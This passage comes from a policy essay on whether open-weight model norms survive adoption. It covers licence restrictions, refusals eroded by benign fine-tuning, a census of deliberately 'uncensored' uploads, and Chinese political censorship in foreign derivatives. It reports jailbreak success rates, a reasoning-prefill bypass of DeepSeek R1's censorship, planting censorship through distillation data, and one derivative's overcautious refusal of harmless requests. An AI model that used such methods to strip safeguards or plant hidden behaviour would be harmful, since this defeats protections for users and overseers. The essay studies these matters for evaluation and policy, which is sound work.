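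Reformers have proposed ways to strengthen the clause. Kyle Mitchell wants a licence that requires adopters to enforce the bans and report suspected breaches, and that lets victims sue. Chae and colleagues would rewrite Apache 2.0 for models, attaching the acceptable use policy and replacing the copyright notice with a model card. They also want hosting platforms to remove models repeatedly linked to misuse, which wouldn't require going to court. All these proposals would place more demands on adopters, while the leading releasers have been reducing theirs.

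### Releasers drop the restrictions

Google dropped its passing-on clause in April 2026, when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Google's announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), gives three reasons: developers should be able to modify the models as they see fit, to run them privately on their own machines, and to know their rights without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". It mentions public bodies among the intended users and cites a Ukrainian project that automates state licensing. Earlier Gemma models stay under the old terms, but an adopter can avoid the clause by upgrading to Gemma 4.

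Meta followed in August with Muse Glimmer, a new open-weight model under an Apache 2.0 licence. Its Llama models had come with the community licence, and the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* still had the copying and naming duties. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for a compressed version of the new model, reports safety tests and strongly recommends that adopters add guardrails, but this advice isn't binding, as the older licence's terms were meant to be.

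The motive seems to be competition. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) summarises reporting that Meta wanted to win developers back from Chinese models such as Kimi K3. The Chinese companies had already loosened their terms. Chae and colleagues describe a DeepSeek licence with an attached list of banned uses, but by V4 the company was using the plain MIT licence. Qwen has become the most popular base for derivatives, and its permissive licences may have helped.

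European law could be pushing in the same direction. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must give technical documentation to the companies that build on them. Chae and colleagues explain that models under a free and open-source licence are mostly exempt, unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. A releaser that adds use restrictions may therefore take on paperwork that a rival with an Apache licence avoids. Google's announcement doesn't mention this, and calling it a cause would be speculative. Still, an exemption that may discourage use restrictions fits poorly with the idea that binding law and releasers' own norms reinforce each other.

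Google and Meta might reply that they have lost very little, because the restrictions were rarely passed on and were hard to enforce. That reply is reasonable for careless or malicious adopters, but weaker for adopters with lawyers.

### Firms that read the terms

The best case for use-restricted licences is that they can influence organisations with something to lose, even though they won't stop criminals. Despite his criticisms, Kyle Mitchell thinks a credible legal threat deters "surprisingly well" among people who read the terms and could face a lawsuit or damage to their reputation. The RAIL Initiative leaves enforcement to each releaser's discretion but argues that the possibility of enforcement is itself a deterrent.

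Some large companies take the licence texts seriously. Databricks' *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* lists the licence and acceptable use policy for models on the company's data platform, and makes customers responsible for complying with them. CrowdStrike, a security company, reprints Meta's Llama licence in its product documentation. In South Korea, SK Telecom's *BigScience RAIL Guide* explains that derivative models must apply the same restrictions. The SK Telecom example is close to what the export camp predicts, because a large foreign company is teaching its own developers a releaser's rule that did not come from any Korean law or treaty.

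These examples show firms copying and explaining the licence terms, but not whether any firm turned down a profitable use because of those terms. Large firms also tend to avoid harassment and fraud for other reasons, including domestic law. The comparison that would settle the question is missing for large firms, as it is for small developers.

One of Meta's restrictions did have practical force. The company's policy for Llama 3.2 withheld the models that handle images from individuals and companies based in the European Union, though Europeans could still use finished products containing them. Durner, in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, recorded that Meta had also blocked downloads from the EU on the models' Hugging Face pages. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeated the exclusion. The download block worked whether or not copyright covered the weights or anyone read the licence,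 though it couldn't stop a European from getting a copy elsewhere. It also restricted who could have the model, which is much easier to check at download than what they will do with it. Jewitt and colleagues advise releasers who need compliance to use access controls of this kind, or signed contracts, alongside the licence.

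## Default refusals: what survives when an adopter changes the model

A health ministry that adopts a model gets its default refusals with the weights. Unlike a model card or a licence, they take effect without anyone having to read or accept them.

### How a refusal gets into the weights

A language model first learns to continue text by training on many documents. Developers usually add refusals afterwards. They may train the model on harmful requests paired with the answers they want, such as an apology and a refusal. Each example changes the model's weights, the numbers it uses to produce text, a little so that a refusal becomes more likely. Developers may also have the model write several answers to one request, score them for helpfulness and harm, and train it to prefer the better ones. The same weights store the model's grammar and medical knowledge, so an adopter who trains the model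 on anything may also change its refusals.

The trained answers are often formulaic. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave two chat models 1,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of the answers to ordinary instructions and over 20% of those to harmful ones. Meta's Llama 3 began half of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot provide information".

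Zhang and colleagues then trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal and, separately, with a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject. It learned both within about 100 training steps. They conclude that a stock refusal is much like a memorised phrase, which is easy to learn and overwrite.

### What there is to inherit

An adopter can inherit only the refusals that the releaser trained into the model, and government testers have found large differences between releasers. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published results for three DeepSeek models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting around refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

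CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a newer Chinese model did better. GLM-5.2, probably the strongest open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyberattack requests, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without overtly malicious wording. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones.

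CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, but tested the American models with their makers' additional filters switched on. Those filters are part of the hosted service, not the weights. The comparison is a fair guide for a ministry choosing between a Chinese download and an American subscription, but it probably exaggerates the difference in the refusals that come from training.

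A joint evaluation of Kimi K3 by the British and American institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network. It completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes gave no refusal rate, and they had turned off the American models' filters to measure those models' full ability, so the results can't be used to rank Kimi's refusals against other models'.

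CAISI is also not a neutral party. Its mandate includes evaluating "adversary" AI, and its DeepSeek announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates". That is no reason to think its numbers are wrong, but it would be good for another organization to replicate them.

The developer's nationality matters much less when harmful requests are made without a jailbreak. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) put 288 such requests to eight chat models for *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of them, and Alibaba's four Qwen3 models with 0.7% to 3.1%. Ministral-8B, from the French company Mistral, was the outlier at 24.3%.

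This makes it hard to calculate a retained share. With Llama-3.1-8B as the parent and Qwen3-8B as the control, the two differ by only 2.4 percentage points, which is too little to divide by. If a Llama derivative refuses a plain request for a bomb recipe, it may well have inherited that refusal from Meta, but a Qwen derivative would probably have refused too. The norm is common to most of the field, and American and Chinese developers both trained it in. Jailbreaks and borderline biology questions would be better for tracing one releaser's influence. (Refusals on political topics, which some Chinese models also have, would be better still.)

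### Harmless training, weaker refusals

Cao and colleagues trained their eight models further to make 138 new versions, most of them with just 1,600 examples. All the training data was harmless. Three datasets contained general instructions with written answers, one contained school maths problems, and one contained medical exam questions.

Before training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to give instructions for robbing a bank. After 1,600 general instructions it began its answer with planning advice, while after 1,600 maths problems it still refused. The same pattern appeared across several models. These are the shares of harmful requests that each one complied with:

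| Model | Original | After general instructions (9 versions) | After maths or medical questions (6 versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |

The results were less consistent in the other models. Across the seven models in the main experiment, training on general instructions raised harmful compliance by at least 10 points in 54 of 63 versions, and by 2 to 10 points in the other nine. Training on maths or medical questions usually changed it by no more than a few points, but the maths problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo 2, an American research model.

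The medical results are only limited reassurance for the ministry, because that dataset consists of exam questions. Thousands of nurses' questions with written answers probably look more like the general instructions.

Maths training may not be reliably safe either. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary training on the same maths problems made Llama-3.1-8B substantially less safe, whereas Cao and colleagues found almost no effect on that model. Differences in training length or safety tests might explain the conflict. In both studies, the outcome depends on details that an adopter would have little reason to think about.

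Chance also affects how many refusals survive retraining. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained small Llama and Mistral models on two of the same instruction datasets and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. Compliance rose substantially in every case. They also repeated each training run with different random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the model complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another. Cao and colleagues found a typical difference of 5 points between seeds, and in one case 26. If the ministry retrains its model after testing it, it should test again before launch.

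### Fine-tunes found on Hugging Face

Models that researchers train themselves may not resemble those that adopters publish, so Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face. Their main sample contained seven fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B. They measured the percentage of harmful requests each model did not comply with, averaged over five sets of tests, and compared this score with its parent model's.

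The Llama group's reported average loss of 4.9 points includes the raw Llama model from before Meta's safety training, which is an ancestor and not a derivative. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points and the median is 2.0. The Qwen group was on average 0.7 points safer than its parent.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. A coding model based on Qwen lost 13.5 points. Another Qwen derivative, apparently built for calling software functions, gained 18.5, but it also refused harmless requests about 30 points more often than its parent. That looks more like indiscriminate caution than better judgement.

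These losses are far smaller than most of those Cao and colleagues measured after training on general instructions. One possible reason is that some uploaders mixed safety examples into their data. Another is that the tests included jailbreaks, which may already have worked on the parent models, leaving less safety to lose. Han and Takahashi chose models with better documentation than usual and included some that people had deliberately made less safe. Their sample of eleven is too small and unusual to establish a typical loss, but it does show that large losses are not universal among published fine-tunes.

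### What changes inside the model

A model that stops refusing may have lost the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still detect the difference and answer anyway. Cao and colleagues designed their experiment to test which of these happens.

Chat software wraps each request in markers, the last of which hands the turn to the assistant. The researchers took the original model's internal numbers at two points: the end of the request, and that final marker just before the answer begins. At each point they trained a probe, a simple classifier that scores how harmful a request looks. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to every further-trained version and measured how far apart the two kinds of request were:

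separation = (average score for harmful requests − average score for harmless requests) / spread of the scores

At the end of the request, every version had between 97% and 113% of the original model's separation, including the version of Ministral that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the final marker, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the rest. Separation at that marker was lower in versions whose compliance with harmful requests had risen more.

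The derivatives still carry the information that a request is harmful, but it seems to have less effect on how the answer starts. This is uncertain because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Still, the finding suggests that repairing the derivatives need not involve teaching them about harm again.

Han and Takahashi tried such a repair by using the safe parent to compute one small change to the weights, which they added to each derivative without further training. In the Llama group, this raised the safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the fine-tunes had lost on average, with little effect on general ability or the handling of harmless requests. In the Qwen group, safety also improved, but general ability and the handling of harmless requests suffered more. The ministry would still have to know that its model needed repairing. Fraser and colleagues think most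 well-intentioned developers are probably unaware that their fine-tuned models have become less safe.

### Which adaptations preserve refusals

Adaptations that barely change the weights are the safest. Compression is the most common example, and moderate compression probably does little harm. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which storing each weight in 2 bits made models more vulnerable than storing it in 4 or 8. On that evidence, the ministry's 4-bit laptop version is probably safer than a 2-bit one, though testing it would still be wise.

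Adopters who train only a small set of extra weights preserve more of a model's refusals than those who change all its weights. After training on general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests under the lighter method and 54% to 84% under full training. Training on narrow tasks also tends to weaken refusals less than training on open-ended ones, with the exceptions already described.

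The content of the answers matters too. Fraser and colleagues had the small Llama model answer the questions in their two datasets, then trained it on its own answers. The training procedure was otherwise the same, but harmful compliance rose far less than with the original answers, and after one pass through one of the datasets it had fallen slightly. They attribute the damage more to new material than to the mechanics of training. This fits with Zhang and colleagues' view of refusals as memorised phrases, since training a model to say what it would have said anyway would do little to overwrite them.

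This advice is of limited use to an adopter like the ministry, which wants to train the model because the model's own answers are not good enough. The ministry could perhaps have the parent model draft answers and ask clinicians to correct them, which would minimize the new material, but Fraser and colleagues did not test that.

### Deliberate removal

Some adopters remove refusals on purpose. The best count comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a census of public uploads between January 2024 and early March 2026. The company found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had intentionally removed safeguards, and 8,164 repackaged copies of such models. On GitHub it found 1,643 applications that used or recommended them. It classed 411 of these, a quarter, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware.

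About 89 new originals appeared each month until late 2025, and about 338 a month after that. Because copies exist on other accounts and websites, deleting an original no longer removes the model from circulation.

Of the models and copies, 57% came from Western parent models and 38% from Chinese ones. The Chinese share of new uploads was 1% in the first quarter of 2024 and has been around half since mid-2025. 10a Labs attributes the rise to people modifying Qwen because it is so widely available. There is little sign here that people target one country's refusals in particular for removal.

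The census can't show what share of adopters do this, because it counts repositories rather than people. One uploader may publish hundreds of models, and a single model may have thousands of users or none. The company also searched by keyword, which finds models advertised as lacking safeguards but misses those that aren't advertised that way. It couldn't count private modifications.

The percentages in the census imply about 3,800 repositories based on Qwen, or roughly 2.5% of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives that Hugging Face counted in August 2026. The dates and counting rules differ, so the true share of public uploads could easily be twice as high, or higher still if many uploaders don't disclose what they changed. Even so, these figures give little support to the idea that most people who modify a model are trying to remove its refusals.

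10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications it found as malicious, based on what they appeared to be for. That figure doesn't measure the share of users who are malicious or what anyone has done with the applications. The company classed the other three quarters as ambiguous. Many were general chatbots, and 16% of all the applications were cybersecurity tools. People who defend networks have a legitimate reason to want fewer refusals, as Hugging Face discovered when American models declined to analyse the code used to attack it.

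### Safeguards that are meant to last

If refusals are easy to train away, whoever releases the model could try to make them harder to remove or leave the dangerous knowledge out of the model.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make refusals more durable by replacing stock apologies in the training data with answers that explain what is wrong with the particular request and suggest something else. They then trained the models further on harmless data. A version of Mistral-7B trained on stock refusals gave harmful answers to 24% of test requests before the further training and 87% after it. With the tailored answers, the figures were 11% and 70%. Across three such tests, the final rate was 16 to 19 percentage points lower with tailored answers than with stock refusals, but all three models still answered most of the harmful requests. The experiments started from raw models with fairly modest safety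 training, so a commercial chat model might keep more of its refusals.

Leaving the knowledge out of the training data has worked much better, within limits. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out material related to biological weapons, then trained language models from scratch on what remained. The stricter version of the filter discarded any document with two or more suspicious terms, about 8% of the main training collection. A gentler version sent some of those documents to a classifier for a second check. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

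The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within a few hundred steps because they leave the knowledge in the model, so an adopter only has to remove the refusal. An adopter of a filtered model has to teach it the subject.

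The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second safeguard, added after training, helped with this, but none of the defences they tested withstood further training combined with supplied information. The models also had only 6.9 billion parameters, and a much more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed.

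Filtering also suits only some norms. It can work for weapons that require specialised knowledge, but it can't do much about harassment or fraud. Writing a cruel message or a convincing lie takes only ordinary language, which no developer can filter out.

Hedlin's case for American open-weight models relies on safeguards that are hard to remove, and filtering the training data comes closest so far. Unlike a licence or a refusal, it would still work when adopters want to discard the norm. But only the developer can filter the data, before training, and adopters who object can choose an unfiltered model. Filtering would therefore spread only as far as the makers of popular models took it up.

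Releasers can also take more time before publishing a model's weights, because afterward they can no longer change every copy at once. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned in August 2026 that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls.

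### Inertia, accident and choice

Adopters who only run, compress or convert a model probably inherit the releaser's refusals by inertia, since the refusals come with the model and removing them would take some effort. These adopters may well be the majority. No treaty is involved, so this is the best evidence so far that exported models carry norms with them.

When an adopter does further training, the model's refusals may weaken unless somebody tests for the loss and repairs it. A ministry that loses refusals this way has not rejected the releaser's norm and might be dismayed to learn of the loss. It may also have many more users than a hobbyist who removed the refusals deliberately.

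On the rival reading, inherited refusals hardly matter because the people most likely to cause harm will deliberately discard them. People remove refusals often enough that a determined person can download a model with them already removed, and a single capable group could do a great deal of damage. Such people may not even need a modified model, because GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both helped develop exploits with their original safeguards in place.

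But some people with bad intentions are neither determined nor well informed, and they will give up when whatever assistant they have refuses their request. Nobody knows how many, because nobody can count attacks that did not happen. For an assistant used by nurses, the more likely dangers are a patient in crisis asking about overdoses or an employee trying to get someone's records, and an ordinary refusal is worth having in both cases.

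## A test case: Chinese political content rules in models adapted abroad

China's rules on political content are easier to trace in adapted models than a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent, which nearly every developer trains into its models. The political rules come from one country, they exist in writing, and no adopter abroad has agreed to them. When a Japanese company's model repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan, the most likely source is the Chinese model it was built on.

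Although many people outside China would call these rules censorship rather than safety, developers train them into the weights much as they train in refusals of weapons requests. What happens to the rules when models are adapted abroad is therefore some guide to what happens to other norms.

### What Chinese law asks of a model

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to adhere to "socialist core values" and forbids content that incites subversion, damages the national image or undermines national unity, as well as obscene content and content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred.

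TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, turned these principles into tests in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Ito and Takaguchi (2025) give the pass marks in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a list of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a list of questions it should answer.

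The standard also requires developers to reject any training data source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and to filter what remains. It lists malware and biological weapons as risks that providers should focus on.

A national standard replaced it in November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft, keeps the 90% mark. But under the new standard, providers should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer all others. A developer could meet both requirements by training its model to answer sensitive questions with the official line.

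The Interim Measures and the 2024 standard apply to services for the public in China, not to a foreign company that downloads the weights. That company still gets a model with the political training, presumably because developers publish much the same model they built for the Chinese market. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) argue that training alone is too unreliable to satisfy the Chinese rules, which gives companies a reason to add filters to their hosted services, and the downloaded weights don't include those filters.

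### Four Japanese derivatives

Ito and Takaguchi found 19 open models from six Japanese companies that were built on Qwen or DeepSeek, and tested four of the Qwen derivatives. Their 300 test questions came from a practice set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published to accompany the 2024 standard. The questions concern overthrowing the state, harming its security or image, and splitting the country.

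They asked 25 open-weight models the questions in Chinese and searched the answers for set phrases. "I cannot answer" counted as a refusal, and "As an AI language model" as a reservation.

| Group | Models | Refusal or reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17 | 40.7% |
| Japanese derivatives of Qwen | 4 | 11.7% |
| Western (all Llama) | 4 | 5.8% |

With the Chinese models as the parent and the Western ones as the control, the retained share is 5.9/34.9. By this measure, the derivatives kept about 17% of the Chinese models' extra reluctance.

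The four models vary widely around that average. Two never refused or hedged, which gives each a retained share of −17%. One did so on 11% of the questions (a retained share of 15%), and one on 35.7% (86%). The three Japanese companies had trained all four models further on Japanese text, so Japanese text alone can't explain why the political training survived in one model and disappeared from two others.

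The comparison groups are also unreliable. The nine Qwen models in the sample, which are the better stand-in for the parent, averaged about 54%, compared with 40.7% for all Chinese models. Using only Qwen as the parent lowers the retained share to 12%. Among the Western models, Llama 2 13B scored 21.3% and the other three scored between 0 and 1.3%. Leaving out Llama 2 13B as well raises the retained share to 21%. Ito and Takaguchi withheld the names of the derivatives, so readers can't compare each one with its own parent. This matters because individual Qwen models ranged from 29.7% to 67%.

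A score of 0 is also ambiguous, because Baichuan 7B, a Chinese model, scored 0 too. The first Llama models hardly ever refused, but their answers were often barely relevant, which suggests they had little training in refusing anything. However, Ito and Takaguchi read the derivatives' answers themselves and concluded that two of the four had lost much of their political character.

Some of the refusals probably have nothing to do with Chinese politics. One question asks how to use false information to build support for Uyghur independence, and a cautious model from any country might decline to answer. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with an older set of 1,156 prompts on topics sensitive in China. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them.

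The choice of language probably raises the result. Japanese customers will mostly ask in Japanese, and Chinese models tend to follow the official line most closely in Chinese. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) tested four Chinese models on sensitive questions about 37 countries. On the ten worst topics, official Chinese framing displaced much of the answer in 24% of cases in English and 59% in Mandarin. One of the four, Qwen 3.5, was about the same in both languages.

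The keyword search, by contrast, tends to undercount answers that follow Chinese political content rules. Asked about Taiwan, one derivative replied that the island was an inseparable part of China and that the Chinese government opposed separatism. At least in translation, this answer contains none of the phrases on the list, so the search would have counted it as an ordinary reply.

The 2024 standard also cannot be the original cause of this behaviour. Alibaba released Qwen 7B in August 2023, six months before the standard appeared, and the model refused or hedged on 64% of the questions. The standard seems to have codified what at least one large developer was already doing, either to comply with the Interim Measures or to prepare for them.

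### Refusing to answer and slanting the answer

An adopter who counted only refusals would have missed nearly all the censorship that Naseh and colleagues found in DeepSeek's R1. They collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, after removing any that GPT-4o, o3-mini-high or a Llama model had flagged as unsafe. R1 openly refused 2.7% of these prompts. For the other 97.3%, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China.

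Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for a less obvious form of suppression. They asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from articles deleted in China, and compared its written-out reasoning with its final answers. The service returned an error or a blank for 12 topics (1.9%). For another 72 (about 11%), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its key terms. Neither happened with 20 topics unconnected with China.

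The China Media Project, an American research group, has studied what happens to this slant when other companies adapt the models. Its report, *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, tested models from ten companies, some of them original Chinese models and some built on those. It distinguishes "hard propaganda", which uses official slogans and flat assertions, from "soft propaganda", which plays down criticism and puts favourable material first. None of the ten companies' models was completely free of both.

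Qwen2.5 will discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages, which is the test most people think of, but it followed the Party line on religious freedom and on human rights in Tibet. The Japanese company Abeja built a model on Qwen2.5. When asked in Japanese about abuses in Xinjiang, Abeja's model briefly listed the allegations alongside Chinese government denials. In one answer it described itself as Alibaba's and said it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". It acknowledged Japanese control of the Senkaku Islands when the question used only that name, but claimed them for China when Colville and colleagues added the Chinese name, Diaoyu.

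Derivatives from companies in California and Germany behaved similarly. Malaysia's NurAI, which is built on DeepSeek, first gave a balanced answer on Taiwan's history, but it gave the Chinese government's position when the testers added a stray apostrophe to the question.

This is good evidence that slanting can survive further training, but it can't reliably show how often that happens, because the study is qualitative and most questions were asked only three times. "Completely free" is also a demanding standard, since a model fails it with a single slanted answer. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which exists to counter foreign influence, funded the work.

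A low rate of slanting is hard to interpret without a control, because models not derived from Chinese ones are not neutral on China either. Fortune (2026) reported tests in which researchers asked models for flyers criticising various rulers. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrote all the flyers about Donald Trump and King Charles but refused all five about Xi Jinping, in one case because such criticism could be illegal in China. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused three of the five about Xi.

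One possible cause is the text that all developers train on. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) uses "censorship bias" to mean what a model picks up from text that has already been censored. Any company that trains on Chinese web pages may import some of this bias, even if it never uses a Chinese model.

The difference between Chinese and other models is still large. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts. Most of the Chinese models complied 55 to 78 percentage points less often when the posts were about accurate claims critical of China than when they were about comparable harmless claims. The exception was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which shows that developers under the same law can export models that behave quite differently.

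A model's answers also depend on where it runs. Colville and colleagues put the same questions to the published weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and to the version on the company's international website. Answers from the weights stayed close to the Chinese government's account of Xinjiang, Taiwan and religious freedom. The hosted version, which could search the web, gave balanced answers on some of these subjects and cited Human Rights Watch. On others it began an answer from foreign sources and then broke off with a refusal, apparently because a filter interrupted it. Anyone who adopts the weights therefore avoids the filter but also loses the search results that had offset the model's training.

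### Distillation: what has to be in the data

Whether distillation passes political training to a student model depends on which of the teacher's outputs the developer uses. DeepSeek trained six smaller models, four based on Qwen and two on Llama, on about 800,000 samples produced with R1. When Naseh and colleagues gave these models the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, the models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of them.

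The team then tried to transfer the censorship deliberately by adding censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and training Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture. With ten censored answers added, the model censored its responses to 82% of new Taiwan questions, and with thirty, 95.5%. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell, so a developer who tested only its ability would not have noticed the censorship. The model also censored responses on Chinese political topics that the added examples did not cover.

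When the ten added answers all used the same refusal, the rate rose from 82% to 98.5%. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that models learn safety refusals quickly when the wording never changes.

In 2026, CTGT, a San Francisco company, ran a different kind of test, using DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach finance to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla, wrote in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* that the training data contained nothing sensitive about China.

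To measure censorship, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere. One pair covered the Great Leap Forward, which led to famine in China, and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the main political pairs, the teacher's scores for the Chinese and foreign subjects differed by 45 points more than chance would explain. The students stayed within one point of the unmodified OpenAI model. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, for example, that DeepSeek's model said there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the student said there was.

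| Experiment | Student's base | Political answers in the training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own distilled models | Qwen and Llama | Possibly a few | 0.15–0.30% of 10,030 prompts censored |
| Taiwan test by Naseh and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 30, added to 1,000 other examples | 95.5% of 200 Taiwan questions censored |
| CTGT's finance models | GPT-OSS | None | Within one point of the base |

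Distillation transferred censorship when the data contained censored answers and mostly didn't when the data was about something else, so the results don't contradict each other. Commenters on the CTGT post called this pattern self-evident, but it wasn't quite, because a student model can pick up a teacher's trait from data that has no visible connection with it, which researchers call subliminal learning. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) altered the behaviour of two teacher models and trained students only on the teachers' harmless outputs. The students still showed part of the altered behaviour when they were given harmful requests.

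Earlier work found this effect mainly when teacher and student started from the same weights. DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models did not, so transfer was unlikely in CTGT's test. Gorlla agrees that transfer is most likely into a base model of Chinese origin, and CTGT planned to test one next. DeepSeek's Qwen-based students censored barely more than its Llama-based ones, which hints that a Chinese base may make little difference. But Qwen and R1 come from different companies and don't share starting weights either.

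Qiu and colleagues mention another study that found much more censorship in the same Qwen-based students than Naseh and colleagues did. The two studies may have defined censorship differently. Naseh and colleagues counted refusals and stock answers, so a student that reasoned at length and then gave a slightly slanted reply would have counted as uncensored.

The result is reassuring for a company that wants a finance model. The health ministry could likewise distil answers about wound care from a Chinese model with little risk that its own model would also learn a position on Taiwan. The risk is much higher for a developer who distils general conversation, including history and current affairs.

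### Retraining R1 on purpose

Some adopters tried to remove the political training. Perplexity, an American search company, released R1-1776 in early 2025, within weeks of R1. According to Naseh and colleagues, the company identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained R1 further on this data.

By the usual measure, the retraining worked completely, as R1-1776 censored none of the 10,030 prompts. Naseh and colleagues had also found that they could get around R1's censorship without any retraining, by writing the start of its reasoning for it. This produced full answers to 97.86% of the prompts. GPT-4.1 rated those answers as more factually accurate than R1-1776's in 58% of cases, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5%. In one example, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen. These ratings come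 from two AI judges, but they suggest that the retraining did more to make R1-1776 answer than to teach it the facts.

R1 evidently retained a good deal of information that it had been trained not to give. So the training-data filtering that the Chinese standard prescribes had not removed the forbidden history, and the stock answers only masked it. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern in reverse with safety refusals. After further training, models still detected that a request was harmful but complied anyway.

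Microsoft also retrained R1 and released the result in 2025 as MAI-DS-R1. It intended this version to answer the blocked political questions and to refuse harmful requests more often than the original. An adopter can therefore discard one of the original developer's norms and strengthen another in the same round of training.

Political slant is harder to remove than refusals. Colville and colleagues report that versions of DeepSeek modified to remove refusals still used the Party's ways of guiding opinion. They also cite studies in which censorship returned after a cleaned model was compressed, so developers who test only the full-size model may miss censorship in the smaller version they release.

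### Would a safety refusal last as long?

The political rules that lasted best are the ones adopters had no reason to notice. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* quotes the technology editor Carl Franzen, who points out that a company's customers ask about their orders rather than Tiananmen. Developers who do check usually ask about the two or three famous topics, and Qwen2.5 handles those well enough to pass. The ministry's nurses could use a model derived from a Chinese one for years without finding out how it answers questions about Xinjiang.

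Refusals to help with nerve agents have just as little to do with a nurse's work, so nobody at the ministry would have a motive to remove them. But a norm that nobody notices can still be lost by accident, and Cao and colleagues measured such losses.

Keeping the inherited slant usually costs a business nothing, while removing it also takes money and a knowledge of Chinese politics that few developers have. Colville and colleagues add that European law further discourages removal, because a company that substantially retrains a model takes on the heavier duties of a provider. Adopters do react when the political training could cost them money. Gorlla says that financial firms have hesitated to use Chinese-based models at all, partly because they fear how one might describe risks in the Chinese property market.

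By the same reasoning, the more a safety refusal obstructs legitimate work, the sooner it is likely to be removed. Refusals to help with malicious code would therefore disappear before refusals to answer questions about toxins, because the latter rarely get in the way.

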